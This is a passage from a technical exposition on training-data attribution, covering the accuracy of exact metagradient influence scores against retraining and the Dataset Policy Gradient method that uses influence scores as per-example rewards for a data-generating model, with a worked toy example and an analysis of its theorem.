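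They also compared this with offline selection, which scores examples over a whole run and then retrains on the best ones. When they fine-tuned all the parameters of the Llama model on half of the candidates, selecting during training with K = 2 gave a test perplexity of 1.89, compared with 1.96 for offline selection. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Selecting during training with the SGD formula gave 2.03. With LoRA and 80% of the candidates, the three results were within 0.013 of each other, which is about the variation between runs.

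The shorter horizon may not be the only reason that selecting data during training works better than offline selection. Selecting during training also updates the scores as the model changes, while offline selection uses scores from an earlier run on different data.

### What exact computation leaves

An exact metagradient avoids errors from the wrong optimizer, an approximate Hessian or missing parameters. But it is the slope at weight 1, so it can still mispredict the effect of removing an example, which takes its weight to 0. With the seed held fixed, the LDS of Chen and colleagues' exact scores on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 for removing a random 1% of the data to 0.78 for removing 5%. On TinyStories, the LDS stayed above 0.99.

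The difference between the two models fits the pattern for learning rate and run length. The image network trained from scratch for 2,000 steps, while the language model started from a pretrained state and trained for 256 steps at a very low learning rate. The models, data and optimizers also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

Ilyas and Engstrom also found that exact scores were nearly perfect for small removals and less accurate for larger ones. They call their method "in some sense optimal among linear predictors", but this applies only close to the original weights. For larger removals, a different set of scores can do better. For instance, one could retrain without an example and set its score to match the result. But no list of individual scores can account for interactions between examples, which require separate terms for pairs or larger groups.

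## How well scores predict retraining

A slope at weight 1 should predict the effect of small removals better than that of large ones. Only retraining can show how small a removal must be, and how long a training run can be, for the prediction to hold.

### MAGIC on three models

Ilyas and Engstrom measured MAGIC's LDS on three models, keeping the original seed for every retraining.

| Model | Training | Measurements |
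|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, from scratch | 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 12 passes (600 steps) | Loss on 50 test pictures |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 4,608 Wikitext passages, 4 passes | Loss on 50 test passages |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA | About 300,000 instruction examples | Loss on 32 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge |

With a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. The existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached only about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

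MAGIC's lead held when Quirke and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with their own implementation and 400 retrained models. MAGIC reached 0.983, SOURCE 0.387 and EK-FAC 0.257. TrackStar, which compares heavily compressed gradients after a correction for curvature, reached 0.184.

MAGIC's accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, and they attribute this to curvature in how the measurement depends on the weights. The LDS compares subsets of equal size, so an error lowers it only by shifting some predictions more than others. This happens because removing data changes the effects of different examples by different amounts. Suppose two examples have scores of 1.00 and 1.10, and each 1% of the data removed raises the effect of the first by 1% of its score and lowers the effect of the second by 1% of its score. With 1% removed, the effects are 1.01 and 1.09, still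 in the predicted order. With 20% removed, they are 1.20 and 0.88, in the reverse order.

### A full pretraining run

Lee and colleagues tested whether exact scores also work while a language model learns a skill from scratch. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on a mixture of half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats:

- worked examples, which solve a problem step by step in the format of the test
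- primitive facts, which are separate calculations such as 88 × 2 = 176
- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in words
- code traces, which write them as lines of a program.

The test consisted of 200 problems that required an addition followed by a multiplication. The training data contained other two-step problems but none in this order. The larger model solved all 200 after a third of its training, and the smaller model solved 189 at the end of its best-documented run.

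On the 86-million-parameter model, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step of the backward pass. Starting from a size of 1 and growing by 0.45% per step, it would pass the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, after

ln(3.4 × 10³⁸) / ln(1.0045) = 88.7 / 0.00449 ≈ 19,800 steps.

The run had 30,518 steps, so the calculation would overflow before it reached the first third of training. In the experiment, each score was for a block of 512 tokens, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite.

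Using 64-bit numbers, which go up to about 10³⁰⁸, would prevent the overflow but wouldn't make the scores useful. Growth of 0.45% per step multiplies the metagradient by more than 10⁵⁹ over the whole run. With slopes that large, a linear prediction of the change in loss from removing a single early block would be impossibly large.

Lee and colleagues instead capped the size of the metagradient during the backward pass, which left the trained model unchanged. This made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. With 12 subsets per seed, neither value is distinguishable from zero. The capped scores are also not exact derivatives, because each time the cap applies, it shrinks the credit of all earlier blocks relative to later ones.

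Scores predicted retraining much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of the 152-million-parameter model, trained for 100 more steps on new blocks and attributed only those steps. For each stretch, they retrained 48 times with a random 1% of the blocks missing and measured the loss on eight test problems.

| Test problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS | Range over the eight problems |
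|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

Retraining results were hardest to predict just as the skill was appearing. Even then, the scores explain a gradual fall in loss but not the jump in accuracy, because the number of solved problems barely changes within a window.

The gradient dot product, computed at the starting checkpoint, had an LDS of only 0.21 and 0.13 on two of the larger model's windows and between −0.08 and 0.10 on four of the smaller model's. Its rankings still looked plausible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, so they would have been easy to believe without retraining.

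### From one run to another

The accurate rankings applied only to the run that produced them. Changing only the batch size, optimizer or damping constant lowered the correlation between two rankings of the same blocks to 0.09 or less. Between rankings from different seeds, the correlation was 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) had already found that random initialization and batch composition change the true effects of removal as well as the estimates.

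TRAK and EK-FAC estimate how a new model would turn out on average, but Ilyas and Engstrom tested them on a single run, which affects the comparison with MAGIC. For small random removals, the LDS is roughly the correlation between the estimated scores and the true slopes in that run. Suppose each run's slopes are the average slopes plus independent noise, and the slopes of two runs correlate at r. Then even a perfect list of average slopes correlates with a single run's slopes at only √r. If r is 0.06, the limit is about 0.25, the same as the older methods' result on CIFAR-10.

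The comparison therefore shows that MAGIC predicts a particular run much better than the older methods do, but it doesn't measure how well those methods predict the average. They are probably far from perfect at that too. Quirke and colleagues describe their LDS for SOURCE as comparable to published results, and the original SOURCE experiments averaged several retrainings per subset. Fine-tuning runs also start from the same pretrained parameters, so their scores may agree more across seeds than those of models trained from scratch.

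A fair test of average attribution needs several seeds per subset, but Vary and colleagues found a way to do it with fewer retrainings. They use the differences between seeds to estimate how much of the variation in outcomes is noise, then correct the correlation for it. Using two seeds per subset, they could reproduce the result of the usual five-seed test with a half to a fifth of the retrainings. They also corrected a bias that comes from using few subsets. On ResNet-9, estimates from 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

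Exact scores from one run are an equally poor guide to the average, but one can average them over several runs. Under the same assumptions, the mean of k runs' scores has a correlation with the true average slopes of

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

With r = 0.08, this is 0.28 for one run, 0.68 for ten and 0.90 for fifty. Each metagradient takes 3 to 5 times as long as training, so computing fifty would take as long as 150 to 250 training runs.

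*Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia advocacy affects the values of language models, used ten seeds for this reason. MAGIC ranked five validation subsets perfectly in every run. Five subsets can be ordered in only 120 ways, so one perfect ranking is weak evidence, but ten leave little doubt that the scores worked within each run. This check doesn't test whether the scores would apply to an eleventh seed.

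Panda and colleagues found that their scores varied 64% less across three seeds, relative to their mean, than those of LESS, a gradient-based method for choosing fine-tuning data. This consistency doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a method that ignored the model could produce identical scores with every seed.

### Predicting the distribution over runs

An average also leaves out how much the runs differ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose predicting how a change to the data would alter the whole distribution of outcomes:

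1. Train the model several times with different seeds.
2. For each run, use its exact scores to predict the change from removing the example.
3. Add each predicted change to that run's measurement.
4. Compare the collection of shifted measurements with the original one.

Suppose two runs end with losses of 2.0 and 2.4, and removing an example would raise the first by 0.1 and lower the second by 0.1. The average effect is zero, but the losses would be 2.1 and 2.3, half as far apart. Someone who wants training to give consistent results would want to find this example.

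Mlodozeniec and colleagues define one influence for the mean, another for the variance, and a third for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another. In a toy regression problem, removing one point shifted the mean prediction most, while removing a different point changed the mean modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. On handwritten digits, they used the inverse-Hessian formula to find examples whose removal would reduce the variance, and the variance did fall when they retrained without those examples. These tests used small networks, so they don't show how well the approach works for language models.

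The same view explains why retraining without a single example often seems to contradict the scores. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the test is "not broken, just noisy". Suppose the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and removing an example shifts the average by 0.002. Making that shift twice its standard error would take 8 × (0.2/0.002)² = 80,000 runs with the example and as many without it.

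For SGD, exact scores provably approach those of the inverse-Hessian formula as training continues, apart from effects in flat directions. The proof allows a non-convex loss but requires a suitably shrinking learning rate and a run that settles into a local minimum. If the run approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some directions, the derivative can grow without limit. On a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 0.9 late in training.

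### Sensitivity and net benefit

Lee and colleagues' rankings of single blocks didn't carry over to other runs, but patterns by type of data did. They took the 5% of blocks with the most helpful scores and the 5% with the most harmful. A data type's lift is its share of either group divided by its share of all blocks, so the lift expected by chance is 1.

They then tested what each type contributed by deleting it. They removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight passes, starting from the checkpoint where the model solved 17 problems, with three seeds for each type. As a control, they removed 3,200 random blocks.

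| Type of data | Lift, most helpful 5% | Lift, most harmful 5% | Problems solved after deletion (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 143.7 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples were over-represented among both the highest and lowest scores. Changing the weight of one such block could strongly raise or lower the loss, but the average score of each type was small and changed sign between windows. Lift therefore measures how much single blocks affect the loss, while deletion measures the net benefit of having the whole type in the training data.

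The sum of the scores for worked examples would have poorly predicted the effect of deleting them all. The average score was close to zero, so the sum predicts little effect, but the deletion left the model unable to solve any problem. Both results can be correct because giving one example slightly more weight may not help when thousands are present, even though the model fails when all of them are removed. The scores also covered the loss over 100 steps, while the deletion experiment measured accuracy after a longer run.

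Lift ranked the four arithmetic types in the same order as the damage from deleting them. This is only suggestive, because a random ranking of four types would match one time in 24. The comparison with random deletion is also imperfect, because deleting an arithmetic type reduced arithmetic from 50% of the data to 42.9%, while deleting the same number of web blocks raised it to 57.1%, which may explain why accuracy improved. Only the worked examples shared the test's format, so deleting them may have removed the model's ability to answer in that format as well as its practice in chaining operations.

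### What cheaper scores find

For larger datasets, researchers mostly rely on scores computed from the finished model. Two studies from late 2026 tested whether these scores identify training text that matters.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. They kept the test questions that only the full-corpus model answered correctly. For each question, they ranked the training sentences by how much more each sentence favoured the correct answer than an incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

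The results depended heavily on the property. In the models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the top sentences had the right construction for phrases such as "there are few cars". The best result was 51% for certain questions and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, such as which country a city belongs to, the best result was 35% on one corpus and 26% on another. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, and a method without curvature correction was always the weakest. BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, found sentences with the right construction for reflexives 100% of the time but did worse than the best influence method on most other properties.

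Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct. For facts, though, two thirds of K-FAC's top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names involved. Fragments without a finite verb, such as the dateline of a news report, made up 22% of the top sentences, and most of these fragments also mentioned a correct name. Sindlinger and colleagues say these fragments rank high because a normalization step gives very short texts extra weight. They used one seed, and checking for a property doesn't show whether a sentence without it was a mistake or real indirect evidence.

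Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested that by retraining. They used EK-FAC to rank 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by influence on each of 15 grammatical phenomena, in five models that differed only in their initial parameters. After setting aside sentences that contained the phenomenon itself, they removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained each model from the same initial parameters in the same data order. Including controls, they trained 270 models.

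For every phenomenon and model, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. The table gives accuracy on sentence pairs for four of the phenomena, averaged over the five models.

| Phenomenon | Full data | Random sentences removed | Influential sentences removed |
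|---|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural verbs | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% |
| "Only" with words such as "ever" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| Reflexives at the start of a clause ("It's herself who…") | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the 60,000 sentences with the most keyword overlap did much less damage, so the scores reflect more than similar vocabulary. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon barely affected the others, with a median loss of 0.3 points.

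The model in the last row scored 6.3%, where guessing would give 50%, so it had come to prefer the ungrammatical sentence almost every time rather than just forgetting the construction. Dai and colleagues removed text that favoured the correct answer, which may have left a corpus that favoured the wrong one. The largest drops generally came from phenomena that the original models had hardly learned, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in those cases they may only have shifted the models' preferences about the templates used to build the test sentences.

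These results are compatible with EK-FAC's LDS of about 0.26 on GPT-2, because removing the top-ranked sentences is a much easier test than ranking random subsets. Even weak scores can select data with a large combined effect. If the scores correlate at only 0.25 with the true effects, both have bell-shaped distributions, and the effects add up, then the top 2.5% of sentences have scores averaging 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and true effects averaging about 0.58 standard deviations above the mean effect. Over 60,000 sentences, that puts their total effect about 35,000 standard deviations above the average for a random group of the same size, while the total for such a group typically varies by only √60,000, or about 245.

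Quirke and colleagues ran a similar check on their 7-billion-parameter model, for which hundreds of retrainings would have taken too much compute. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC scored highest raised the loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. This confirms that MAGIC found influential tokens, but a much less accurate method might have passed this test. Neither this check nor Dai and colleagues' experiment tested whether the scores predict the size of the change.

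### Size of change, length of run and level of grouping

The evidence is strongest for removing a random 1% of the data from the same run, where exact scores predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly for both images and text. The predicted changes can be tiny. In Lee and colleagues' four windows, the loss typically varied between subsets by 0.08% to 1.1% of its value. For larger removals of selected data, retraining supports the direction of the predictions but not their size.

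**Length of run.** No fixed number of steps separates reliable scores from unreliable ones. Lee and colleagues' scores failed to predict retraining over 400 steps, while Ilyas and Engstrom's predicted it over 600 on an image network whose training they had made smooth. Deng and colleagues found that both the learning rate and the length of the run matter for approximate scores. None of these experiments found accurate scores over a full language-model pretraining run, so anyone using a longer window would need to check the scores by retraining on at least a few dozen subsets of the data.

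Scores can rank single examples accurately within a run, but in Lee and colleagues' experiments only the patterns by type of data held across runs. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models for tabular data that learn from synthetic tasks, and found that grouping made less difference. Influence-score rankings of single tasks were already fairly stable across seeds and checkpoints, at 0.85, and grouping the tasks by the process that generated them raised this to 0.91. Grouping averages out noise, but it doesn't add the interactions between examples that the scores leave out, so deciding whether to drop a whole type of data still requires training without it.

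## From influence score to reward

The Dataset Policy Gradient (DPG) trains a generator to write datasets that make the measurement Φ on a target model as high as possible. Let ψ stand for the generator's parameters and π_ψ(x) for the probability that it writes the text x, while θ still stands for the target model's parameters. The quantity to maximize is

F(ψ) = average of Φ(A(D)) over datasets D drawn from π_ψ.

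We can't differentiate through the generated text because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Reinforcement learning instead changes the generator's probabilities, which can vary continuously.

### One reward for a whole dataset

The standard formula for the gradient of such an average is REINFORCE, which *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits to Williams in 1992. For a dataset of n independently written examples, it is

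∇F = average of Φ(A(D)) · Σ ∇log π_ψ(x_i).

A small step in ψ along the vector ∇log π_ψ(x_i) makes the generator more likely to write x_i. All n of these vectors have the same multiplier, so it takes many datasets to distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

*Learning To Simulate* (2018) used rewards of this kind. Its policy chose only the settings of a simulator, which produced a training set, and the reward was the validation accuracy of a model trained on that set. A language model, by contrast, has to write every example. In the largest DPG experiment, each target model trained on 98,304 generated texts. If those texts contributed independently and about equally to Φ, the correlation between one text's contribution and the total would be 1/√98,304, or about 0.003. Thrush and colleagues estimate that learning from such rewards could take thousands of times more computation than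 ordinary reinforcement learning of a language model.

One way to reduce this noise is to subtract a baseline from the reward of x_i. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves, for teams of agents, that this leaves the average gradient unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own actions. Here, each example plays the role of an agent, and a natural baseline is the measurement after training without that example. The reward for x_i is then

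Φ(A(D)) − Φ(A(D without x_i)),

which is the removal effect with its sign reversed. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) splits a reward shared by several agents in a similar way, by comparing it with the reward if one agent had taken a default action.

Removal effects give each example its own reward and, on average, the exact gradient of F. Influence scores approximate these effects linearly, without retraining the model for each example.

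### Reweighting the examples already drawn

Thrush and colleagues reach the influence score by a different route. Suppose the current generator, with parameters ψ₀, has already written a dataset. A slightly different generator would write some of these texts more often and others less often. Instead of drawing a new dataset from it, one can keep the old texts and give each the weight

w_i = π_ψ(x_i) / π_ψ₀(x_i).

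A text that becomes 1% more likely gets weight 1.01. The weights multiply the losses in the target model's training, which gives a surrogate objective:

F′(ψ) = average of Φ(A(w, D)) over datasets D drawn from π_ψ₀.

The datasets in F′ no longer depend on ψ, so only the weights do. The chain rule gives

∇F′ = average of Σ (∂Φ/∂w_i) · ∇w_i.

Because the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, ∇w_i = w_i ∇log π_ψ(x_i). At ψ = ψ₀ every weight is 1, and ∂Φ/∂w_i is the influence score τ_i. The result is

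∇F′ = average of Σ τ_i ∇log π_ψ(x_i).

This has the same form as REINFORCE, but each example now has its own reward.

Everything up to this point is exact for F′, and the approximation is using F′ in place of F. An exact reweighting would leave training unchanged and multiply the outcome Φ(A(D)) by the product of all the ratios w_i. Differentiating this product gives REINFORCE again, with one reward for the whole dataset. DPG instead moves the ratios inside the training run, where each one multiplies a single example's loss. The two reweightings would have the same average if the measurement were a sum of separate contributions from the examples, each proportional to that example's weight. In real training, the examples interact and the measurement is nonlinear in the weights, so the averages can differ.

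### The algorithm

In the DPG experiments, the prompts are Wikipedia articles and the generator's task is to paraphrase them. One update of the generator goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample G texts for each prompt. Thrush and colleagues use G = 4.
3. Pool all the texts into one training set, or divide them into G sets that each contain one text per prompt.
4. Train the target model on each set with every weight at 1, and compute Φ.
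5. Differentiate back through the training run to get each text's influence score, and use it as the text's reward.
6. Compare each reward with the rewards of the other texts for the same prompt to get the text's advantage.
7. Change the generator's parameters to make texts with positive advantages more likely and texts with negative advantages less likely.

The target model then returns to its original parameters, and the updated generator produces new texts for the next update. The procedure keeps the final generator and discards every trained target model.

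Because of this reset, the reward always applies to a target model that starts from its original parameters and trains for a fixed number of steps. If the target kept training from one update to the next, it would already have learned from the earlier texts. The generator would then learn what to add to a model with that history, and its final dataset might not work on a fresh copy.

With pooling, which Thrush and colleagues call cross-group batching, each update needs only one target run. In their largest experiment, four paraphrases of each of 24,576 articles gave the 98,304 texts, enough for 96 training steps of 1,024 texts. Splitting the paraphrases into four separate sets would have required four runs, with 256 texts per step. They used pooling in nearly all their experiments because it was faster and made little difference to the results.

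Pooling also makes the rewards easier to compare, because all four paraphrases of an article get their scores from the same run. With separate sets, each would get its score from a different run, so part of the difference between their rewards would come from the other texts in those runs. However, four paraphrases of one article are not the independent draws that the theory assumes, and they may be partly redundant as training data.

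### Group-relative advantages

The comparison in step 6 comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model to solve mathematical problems. An earlier method, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline. GRPO uses the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt. The advantage of output i is

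Â_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose the four paraphrases of an article have influence scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 millionths. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. All four scores are positive, but the update makes the first two texts less likely. This is reasonable because the generator has to write something for every prompt, so the advantages should compare the texts with each other.

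Every token in a text gets the text's advantage. GRPO limits how much a batch can change the generator by clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move the ratio outside a narrow range around 1. An optional penalty keeps the generator close to a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient to 0.04, while Thrush and colleagues set it to 0, so their objective has no term that keeps the generator's writing close to its original style.

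Subtracting the group mean fits the theory well. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that subtracting this mean is the same as subtracting the average reward of the other outputs, up to a factor of G/(G − 1). For a group of G = 4 outputs, the factor is 4/3, which only changes the length of the update.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger departure from the derivation. If another article's paraphrases had scores ten times as large, their advantages would be the same as above, but under the derivation that article should have ten times the effect on the generator. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when rewards are either 0 or 1 and groups are large, the division makes GRPO maximize 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the success rate on a prompt. A small improvement in p then counts 1/√(p(1 − p)) times as much, which is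 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt.

Influence scores are not 0 or 1 and have no maximum that every prompt can reach, so this reassurance doesn't apply to DPG. All the prompts share the generator's parameters, so changing how much each prompt counts can change the result of training. The division is still useful in practice because the size of an influence score depends on the measurement, the target's learning rate and the number of texts in a batch. Without the division, the generator's learning rate would need adjusting whenever one of these changed.

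GRPO also averages over the tokens of each text, while the gradient of log π_ψ(x) is a sum over them, so the same advantage has less effect per token in a long text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that GRPO has a bias that can make incorrect answers progressively longer. It proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which also omits the division by the standard deviation. Thrush and colleagues limited their texts to 128 tokens, so length could not grow far.

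### A generator with two outputs

A small example shows how well the surrogate works before any of GRPO's changes. The generator writes y = 1 with probability p = 0.8 and y = 3 otherwise. The target model has one parameter, which starts at 0. Its loss is ½(θ − y)², and it takes one step with a learning rate of 0.2. This brings it to

θ = 0.2 × the batch average of w_i y_i.

The measurement is Φ = −(θ − 0.4)², which is highest when the batch average is 2. At p = 0.8 the average is only 1.4, so the generator should write more 3s, which means the gradient with respect to p should be negative.

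A batch size of 2 gives three possible batches. In the table, an example's removal reward is the measurement with the example included minus the measurement with its weight set to 0.

| Batch | Probability | θ | Influence scores | Removal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.09 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.04 | 0.6 | −0.12, −0.12 | −0.03, −0.03 |

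The derivative of log π with respect to p is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a 1 and −1/0.2 = −5 for a 3. With influence scores as rewards, the average gradient is

0.64 × 2 × 0.04 × 1.25 + 0.04 × 2 × (−0.12) × (−5) = +0.112.

With removal rewards, it is

0.64 × 0.125 + 0.32 × (0.0125 − 0.45) + 0.04 × 0.30 = −0.048,

which is the true gradient of F. The influence scores are exact derivatives, but they push the generator the wrong way.

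Most of the difference comes from the mixed batch. It puts θ at the best value, where Φ is flat, so both examples score 0 and the generator learns nothing from its best dataset. Measured by removal, the 3 contributed 0.09 and the 1 only 0.01. In the batch of two 1s, θ is too low and more weight on either 1 would raise it, so both get positive rewards even though a 3 would have been better.

For any batch size B, the average measurement is

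−0.04 [(m − 2)² + V/B],

where m is the mean of w·y for one example and V is its variance. As p rises, m changes at the rate −2 whether one draws new data or reweights the old, so the first term contributes −0.096 to both gradients. The variance differs. It changes at the rate −2.4 with new data and −10.4 with reweighted data:

∇F = −0.04 (2.4 − 2.4/B)

∇F′ = −0.04 (2.4 − 10.4/B).

The two differ by 0.32/B, all of which comes from the variance term. To see why reweighting changes the variance faster, suppose p rises from 0.80 to 0.81. The real generator produces 5% fewer 3s, so their contribution to the average of y² falls by 5%. Reweighting keeps all the 3s and multiplies each by 0.95. Squaring that weight gives 0.9025, so their contribution falls by almost 10%.

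| Batch size | True gradient | Influence scores as rewards | Influence scores minus batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.0480 | +0.1120 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.0720 | +0.0080 | −0.0360 |
| 10 | −0.0864 | −0.0544 | −0.0691 |
| 100 | −0.0950 | −0.0918 | −0.0931 |
| 1,000 | −0.0959 | −0.0956 | −0.0957 |

The sign is right for batch sizes of 5 or more, but the error still shifts the value of p at which the generator stops changing. With influence scores alone, a generator training on batches of 10 would settle at p = 0.61, although p = 0.5 is best. It would settle at 0.501 with batches of 1,000, and would end up writing only 1s with batches of 2.

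The last column treats the whole batch as one GRPO group but leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean improves the gradient here and puts the stopping point at exactly 0.5 for every batch size above 2. It can do this because the batch mean depends on every example, since each one moves θ and so changes the scores of the others. An independent baseline would leave the average gradient unchanged. The dependence happens to help in this case, but in the DPG experiments a group was only four texts in batches of about a thousand, so any such correction would be small.

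### The theorem and its proof

Thrush and colleagues prove that the two gradients are close under certain conditions, for a target model trained by SGD with learning rate η and batch size B. Their Theorem 3.1 uses the plain policy gradient without GRPO. It says that for every generator,

‖∇F − ∇F′‖ = O(η^(1/4) B^(−1/2) + √(ηT)),

where T measures the length of training. The O means that the bound holds up to a constant factor, which the theorem doesn't specify.

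The proof compares training the target model on fresh data from a slightly changed generator with training it on reweighted data from the original generator.

1. **Equal first moments.** At any given θ, the average loss gradient is the same in both, because the ratio π_ψ/π_ψ₀ exactly corrects for the difference in frequency. The second moments, meaning the averages of products of gradient entries, are unequal because reweighting squares the ratio.

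2. **Continuous time.** The proof replaces each run with a random process that moves continuously. The average gradient sets its direction, and random noise stands in for the choice of examples. Fontaine, De Bortoli and Durmus (2020), in *Convergence rates and approximation results for SGD and its continuous-time counterpart*, bound the distance between SGD and this process by a constant times η^(1/2)/B + η, apart from a logarithmic factor.

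3. **The effect of unequal noise.** The two processes have the same average direction but different noise. If the loss is convex, the shared direction cannot push them apart, so the distance between them is at most √(ηT) times the difference in noise. That difference is roughly proportional to r, the distance between the old and new generator's parameters.

4. **From parameters to measurements.** Φ can change only at a limited rate as θ changes, so if the trained parameters are close, F and F′ are too.

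5. **From values to gradients.** If two smooth functions differ by at most ε within a distance r of some point, their gradients at that point differ by at most 2ε/r + Lr, where L limits how fast the gradients change.

The unusual exponents come from step 5. The part of ε that comes from unequal noise is proportional to r, so dividing by r leaves a term of size √(ηT). The part from step 2, ε₀, doesn't depend on r. The best choice of r balances 2ε₀/r against Lr and gives an error proportional to √ε₀. The square root turns η^(1/2)/B into η^(1/4)B^(−1/2).

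### Steps or continuous time

In the theorem's statement, the target trains for "T steps", but in its proof the final model is iterate number T/η, so T is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Fontaine and colleagues use the same convention, and the constant in their bound depends on T. If N is the number of steps, then T = ηN and the second term is η√N instead of √(ηN).

The difference is large for realistic settings. In one experiment, Thrush and colleagues trained GPT-2 by SGD for 96 steps with a learning rate of 5.12 × 10⁻⁴ and batches of 1,024. The second term is 0.22 if T is 96 and 0.005 if T is 96η. These numbers omit the constants, so they don't estimate the actual error. The two readings also differ in how the error depends on the settings. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves √(ηN) unchanged but reduces η√N by about 30%.

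If T is read as continuous time, the stated bound omits a term. Step 2 of the proof includes a term of size η, which becomes √η in the final result. For the same run, √η is about 0.023, several times larger than either of the two terms in the theorem. The constant can absorb it if T is fixed, but not if T may become very small. If T is a number of steps, √(ηT) is always at least √η, so it covers the missing term. The statement is then still true as long as ηN stays bounded, but the bound is looser than the proof allows.

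The second term should also shrink as the batch size B grows. Averaging over B examples divides the variance of the gradient by B, as Fontaine and colleagues note, but the process in the proof has the noise of a single example. Including the factor of 1/B would change √(ηT) to √(ηT/B). The published bound is looser than necessary because its second term stays the same however large the batch is, whereas the gap in the two-output example is proportional to 1/B.

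### Where the experiments leave the theorem

Several of the theorem's assumptions hold for simple models but not for the language models in the experiments. The loss must be convex and its gradients bounded, which is true of logistic regression on bounded data. Without convexity, step 3 fails because two nearby processes with the same average direction can move apart wherever the loss curves downwards. The bound would then grow exponentially with training time.

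The proof also assumes that the gradients of different examples vary by some minimum amount in every direction of parameter space. The constant in the bound grows as this minimum shrinks. A language model has millions of parameters, and generated paraphrases may hardly vary the gradient in many directions, so the constant could be enormous. Another assumption limits the second derivative of F′ with respect to the generator's parameters. This is a form of metasmoothness, which standard training often lacks.

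The most important mismatch between the theorem and the experiments is the optimizer. The theorem covers SGD, but the generators learned well only when the target model was trained with Adam. Thrush and colleagues expect a similar bound to hold for Adam, with some remaining error because Adam's steps depend on the second moment of the gradient.

That dependence breaks the first step of the proof. An SGD step is proportional to the batch gradient, so if the average gradients are equal, the average steps are too. But Adam divides by the square root of an average squared gradient, which includes the noise. Take a parameter whose gradient averages 0.01 and varies between examples with a standard deviation of 1. In batches of 1,024, the average squared gradient is 0.0001 from the mean plus about 0.001 from the noise. The noise therefore largely determines the length of the step, and reweighting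 misestimates how that noise changes as the generator changes. Fresh and reweighted data can therefore move the target model by different amounts on average, so a smaller learning rate over the same total distance wouldn't necessarily remove the error, though a larger batch would still reduce it.

The theorem also concerns only the average gradient. Each update uses one sample of texts, and the bound does not limit how noisy that sample is or ensure that the gradient is large enough to learn from. A failure with SGD would therefore not contradict the theorem, and the theorem does not cover success with Adam. Experiments are needed to determine whether influence scores make useful rewards for language models.

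## What generators learned from exact influence rewards

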